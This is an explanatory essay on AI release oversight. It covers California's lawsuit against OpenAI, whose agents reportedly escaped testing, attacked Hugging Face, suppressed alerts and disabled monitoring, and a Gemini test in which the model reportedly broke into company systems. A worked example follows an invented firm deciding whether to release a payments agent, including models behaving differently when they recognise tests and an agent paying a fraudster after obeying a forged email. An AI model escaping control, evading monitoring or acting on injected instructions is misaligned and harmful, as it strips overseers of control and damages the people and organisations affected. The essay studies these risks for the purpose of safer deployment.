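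In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord creates no legal duty to do so. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support this commitment, ITPro reported. Because the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms of access, quite different programmes could satisfy the pledge.

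A company that misleads people about how well it keeps a promise can face legal consequences, even if the promise was voluntary. California is now making a version of this argument against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors. The 31-page complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so it covers both the company and the board that is supposed to oversee it.

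California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under constant oversight. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also refers to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

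Bonta's most quoted figure is that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that checks carefully for failures will also report more of them than one that doesn't.

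OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since the incident the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations in ways that produce far larger totals. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunctions it seeks probably matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking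 incident* reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

Unlike an embedded assessor, a court can compel OpenAI to hand over internal messages, make its executives answer questions under oath, and punish it for disobeying an order. But courts are slow. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a trial could be years away. By then OpenAI will have trained and released many more models, and its reviewers will have had to judge each one without knowing how the court will rule.

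## One release decision, worked from start to finish

Wrenfield, an invented company, sells accounting software to 1,000 small businesses. Its current AI agent reads invoices and drafts payments, which a person then approves. A new version would pay suppliers without that approval, correct the accounts and answer suppliers' emails. The product team wants to release it to every customer on 1 March and expects it to run 100,000 tasks a day, about 100 for each customer.

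Wrenfield has adopted the model charter, but its review body has seven members, three employees and four outsiders. Two members can stop an ordinary step by refusing it, and a single outsider can stop an irreversible step.

### The proposal

The agent's new access triggers the review because it would let the agent move money on its own. The head of product writes a proposal that sets out the benefits, the safeguards, how to switch the agent off, and the people it could hurt, including suppliers who never chose to deal with it. She defines a severe failure as one that costs anyone more than $1,000, permanently destroys records, or enters a computer system without permission. Agents have entered systems without permission before. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems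 during a test, once by guessing passwords and twice by using login details it found in public.

The agent had no severe failures in 300 realistic test tasks. This is the proposal's main evidence for its conclusion that the agent is safe to release.

The review body gives the proposal to an engineer outside the project. She reads the records of all 300 runs, repeats 30 of them and agrees that none ended in a severe failure. She also tries the off switch, which takes four minutes to stop every task. But she finds that the testers made up all 300 tasks themselves, and that the proposal doesn't estimate how high the failure rate could still be.

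### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the agent fails severely in a share p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The reviewer looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

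p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 300 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of severe failures. At 100,000 tasks a day, that limit would be 1,000 severe failures daily.

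The head of product objects that the agent is surely much better than that. She may be right, because the limit is the highest rate that the tests can't reasonably rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% level is also a choice, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for Wrenfield rises to about 1.5%.

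To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs. If a tester needs an hour to set up and check each run, the testing would take one person about 17 years. Even if every run were clean, the agent could still cause up to ten severe failures a day.

### Interests and a recusal

Before the meeting, each member discloses any interest in the outcome. One outsider, a payments specialist, advises a bank that would earn fees from the agent's transfers. She recuses herself, answers the others' questions about how quickly a bank can reverse a payment, and leaves before the discussion. An employee discloses that his department would handle complaints about the agent. The others decide this gives him no reason to favour the launch, and he stays. Six members remain, three of them outsiders.

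### Four possible decisions

The members can approve a full release, approve a staged release, defer the release or refuse it. In a staged release, the agent would handle 1% of tasks for 30 days, and the company would pause it at the first severe failure. The table is based on the assumption that nobody intervenes in the first 30 days of a full release.

| Decision | If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks | If it fails once in 100,000 | What Wrenfield learns |
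|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | About 300 severe failures | About 30 | A great deal, at its customers' expense |
| Approve in stages | 95% chance of a failure and a pause | 26% chance of a failure and a pause | The result of up to 30,000 real tasks |
| Defer for more tests | None while it waits | None while it waits | As much as the tests are realistic |
| Refuse | None | None | Nothing about this version |

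Refusal would be right if no likely evidence could make unsupervised payments acceptable. The team could then come back with a different design, such as one where a person still approves each payment.

If the members defer the release, Wrenfield could use the time to replay old work with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes this method. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model answer instead. For agents, another model imitates the tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm under study. In a trial based on about 120,000 records of employees' programming work, a third model tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost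 the 50% expected from guessing.

Wrenfield has years of invoices from its older agent and could replay 30,000 tasks in six weeks, but the delay would cost it sales. Anthropic accepted a similar cost in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

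### The staged release in numbers

One per cent of the traffic is 1,000 tasks a day, so there are 30,000 runs in 30 days. The agent passes the stage only if every run is clean, which has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

| True rate of severe failure | Failures a day at full release | Chance of passing the 300 tests | Chance of passing the 30-day stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 5% | Almost none |
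| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 74% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 97% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99.7% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every ten days | 99.97% | 97% |

An agent that would cause 100 severe failures a day has a 74% chance of passing the 300 tests, but it would probably fail within a day or two of the staged release.

The rule also pauses about a quarter of the agents that fail only once in 100,000 tasks. If Wrenfield waited for a second failure before pausing, it would let 96% of these agents through, but it would also let through 20% of the agents that fail once in 10,000 tasks, instead of 5%. The members keep the stricter rule because the company loses some days of work in a pause, while even the better agent would cause one severe failure a day at full release.

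They set the rule before the stage begins, as researchers do with stopping limits in drug trials, because after a failure the team will probably find something unusual about the task and argue that the failure shouldn't count.

### Where the arithmetic breaks

These figures assume that somebody notices every severe failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If Wrenfield notices only half of its severe failures, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks passes the stage 22% of the time instead of 5%. Some failures also appear late. For example, a customer may discover a false payment while closing the month's accounts. The members therefore require a person to check every payment in the stage against the original invoice, and they want to wait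 two more weeks after the last task before calling the stage clean.

**The tests may differ from real use.** Wrenfield's testers wrote tidy invoices, while customers receive blurred scans and forged bills. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it acknowledged that no evaluation can represent every real-world workflow, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. Replaying real work is better but can still mislead. Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because their simulation did not match the real system closely enough. With an error of that size, Wrenfield could forecast one severe failure a day and get 21.

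The first customers can be unrepresentative too. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the US government (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Hand-picked partners may be more careful than the customers who follow, so Wrenfield has to choose its first customers at random.

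**Failures may come in clusters.** Suppose ten of Wrenfield's 1,000 customers use an old accounting format, on which the agent fails once in 100 tasks, and that it never fails for anyone else. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the company gives the agent to ten random customers for this stage, there is a 90% chance that none of them uses the old format, in which case the agent passes. If it instead gives the agent a random 1% of every customer's tasks, about 300 of the 30,000 involve the old format, and the chance of passing falls back to 5%. The members choose the second method, although it exposes all the customers to some risk.

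Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that clustering is a realistic worry because much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to trigger bad behaviour. They estimate how likely each test request is to trigger it, even if a single attempt looks safe, and extrapolate from the ten most dangerous requests. Using at most 1,000 requests, they forecast how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Wrenfield could learn more from its 300 tasks by running each many times, but a forecast that is too low by a factor of ten could lead it to expect one severe failure a day when there would be ten.

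**The agent may behave differently when tested.** Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of a model records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. Suppose that Wrenfield's agent recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only three of the 300 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and three runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 63%. This is a worst case, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. In the same research, models mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise, and the copy labelled only 5.1% of them as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model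 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

**The first failure may be too harmful.** A pause protects everyone except the people hurt by the first failure. It also doesn't help against disasters too rare to show up in the early stage. If the agent could ruin a customer once in ten million tasks, this would happen about every 100 days at full release, but the 30-day stage would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. Even a replay of a million tasks would probably miss it. Wrenfield therefore has to limit what the agent can do. The members cap each payment at $5,000, allow payments only to suppliers the customer has paid before, require daily backups that the agent can't reach, and block every website not on an approved list.

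### The vote and the dissent

Each of the six members writes down a first view before they discuss the proposal. Five refuse the full release. Five vote for the staged release, and one outsider, a consumer lawyer, votes against it. The members have classed the stage as reversible because Wrenfield can switch the agent off and has agreed to repay any loss within two days, so one refusal isn't enough to stop it.

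The lawyer wants the company to replay the 30,000 old tasks first. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, she writes, there is a 95% chance that the failure will first be discovered at a real business, and a small supplier can miss payroll within two days. The majority answer that replays can't show how the agent reacts to new kinds of fraud and the payment cap limits the damage. But they accept part of her argument and require the replays before any vote on expanding the release.

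The dissent is strong. Replays would take six weeks and might find a common failure without hurting anyone. The majority's best reason for going ahead is the cap, and their decision would be hard to defend without it.

### The chief executive objects

Wrenfield's chief executive is angry about the result because a competitor will launch in two weeks. He proposes giving the agent 10% of the traffic for three days. He points out that this would also produce 30,000 runs, so by the body's own arithmetic the evidence would be the same.

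He is right about the number of runs, but the risk is greater. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and the company takes two days to notice a failure. In those two days, about two more failures would happen at 1% of traffic and about 20 at 10%. Three days would also miss the end of the month, when customers' accounts are busiest. The members reject the change but tell him their view would change with proof that monitoring catches severe failures within an hour and with test runs on month-end accounts.

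At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, so a chief executive there could have gone ahead with the release. Under Wrenfield's charter, the chief executive can appeal the refusal, but neither he nor the full board can overrule it, because the losses would fall on customers and suppliers.

His objection goes into the record, which Wrenfield completes before the first task runs:

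| Entry | What Wrenfield writes |
|---|---|
| Step and version | This version of the agent, 1% of all customers' tasks, 30 days |
| Evidence | 300 clean runs on invented tasks; upper limit about 1%, if they resemble real use |
| Independent check | 30 runs repeated; off switch takes four minutes |
| Interests | One recusal and one minor interest, with reasons |
| Options | Why the members preferred stages to full release, deferral and refusal |
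| Votes | Full release 1–5; staged release 5–1 |
| Dissent | The lawyer's reasons in her own words, and the majority's reply |
| Conditions | Payment cap, supplier list, backups, website list, manual checks, repayment |
| Pause rule | First severe failure; the duty engineer, by name, switches the agent off |
| Forecast | Each member's estimate of the chance of a pause |
| Objection | The chief executive's proposal, the answer, and what would change it |
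| Decision to proceed | The name and signature of the executive who takes responsibility |
| Next review | The date, and a statement that a clean stage doesn't authorise expansion |

The entry on evidence replaces the proposal's claim that the agent is safe, so a later reader can see how little the company knew.

### What happens next

On the seventeenth day, after about 17,000 tasks, the agent follows instructions in a forged email and pays $4,800 to a fraudster who has taken over a known supplier's account. The duty engineer switches the agent off. The head of product argues that a human clerk would have been fooled too. She may be right, but the pause rule has no exception for mistakes that people also make.

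After one failure, the agent's true failure rate is still uncertain. If it failed more often than about once in 5,700 tasks, there was at least a 95% chance of an earlier failure. It could still cause up to 18 severe failures a day at full release, or it could be one of the better agents that the rule pauses by bad luck. The team changes how the agent handles new bank details and asks to resume. The members restart the count from zero because the earlier runs tested a different version.

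If the new version completes 30,000 tasks without a severe failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which still allows ten severe failures a day at full release. Wrenfield would then need a further stage at 10% of the traffic. Over 30 days this would give 300,000 runs, and a clean result would lower the limit to one failure a day. But an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing that stage without a failure. The members will have to decide beforehand what rate they can accept, and may need to allow a small number of failures.

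### If Wrenfield published the weights

Suppose Wrenfield instead wants to publish the weights of the agent's model, so that customers can run it on their own computers. The advantages are that businesses could keep their accounts private and outside researchers could examine the model.

But Wrenfield can't limit a published model to 1% of users, because anyone who downloads the file can pass it on. The off switch works only on the company's own servers. The company also no longer sees the tasks, so it may never hear of the first severe failure. If the agent fails severely once in 10,000 tasks and customers together run 100,000 tasks a day, they will have about 300 severe failures a month. If Wrenfield publishes a corrected version, it can't make anyone install it.

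The payment cap also becomes ineffective. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes such guardrails as trivial to remove from models with published weights. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that, it turned out after release, could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely.

Wrenfield could first run the 30-day stage on its own servers. That would give it useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but 30,000 clean runs with the safeguards in place are little evidence of how a copy would behave after a criminal had altered it to commit fraud. Wrenfield could also give the file to ten partners under contract, but a single leak would turn the limited release into a full one.

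The members can now approve, defer or refuse, and waiting is worth more than before because they can't correct a mistaken approval. The voting rule also changes, so if the members vote 5–1 again, with the consumer lawyer against, her refusal stops the publication.
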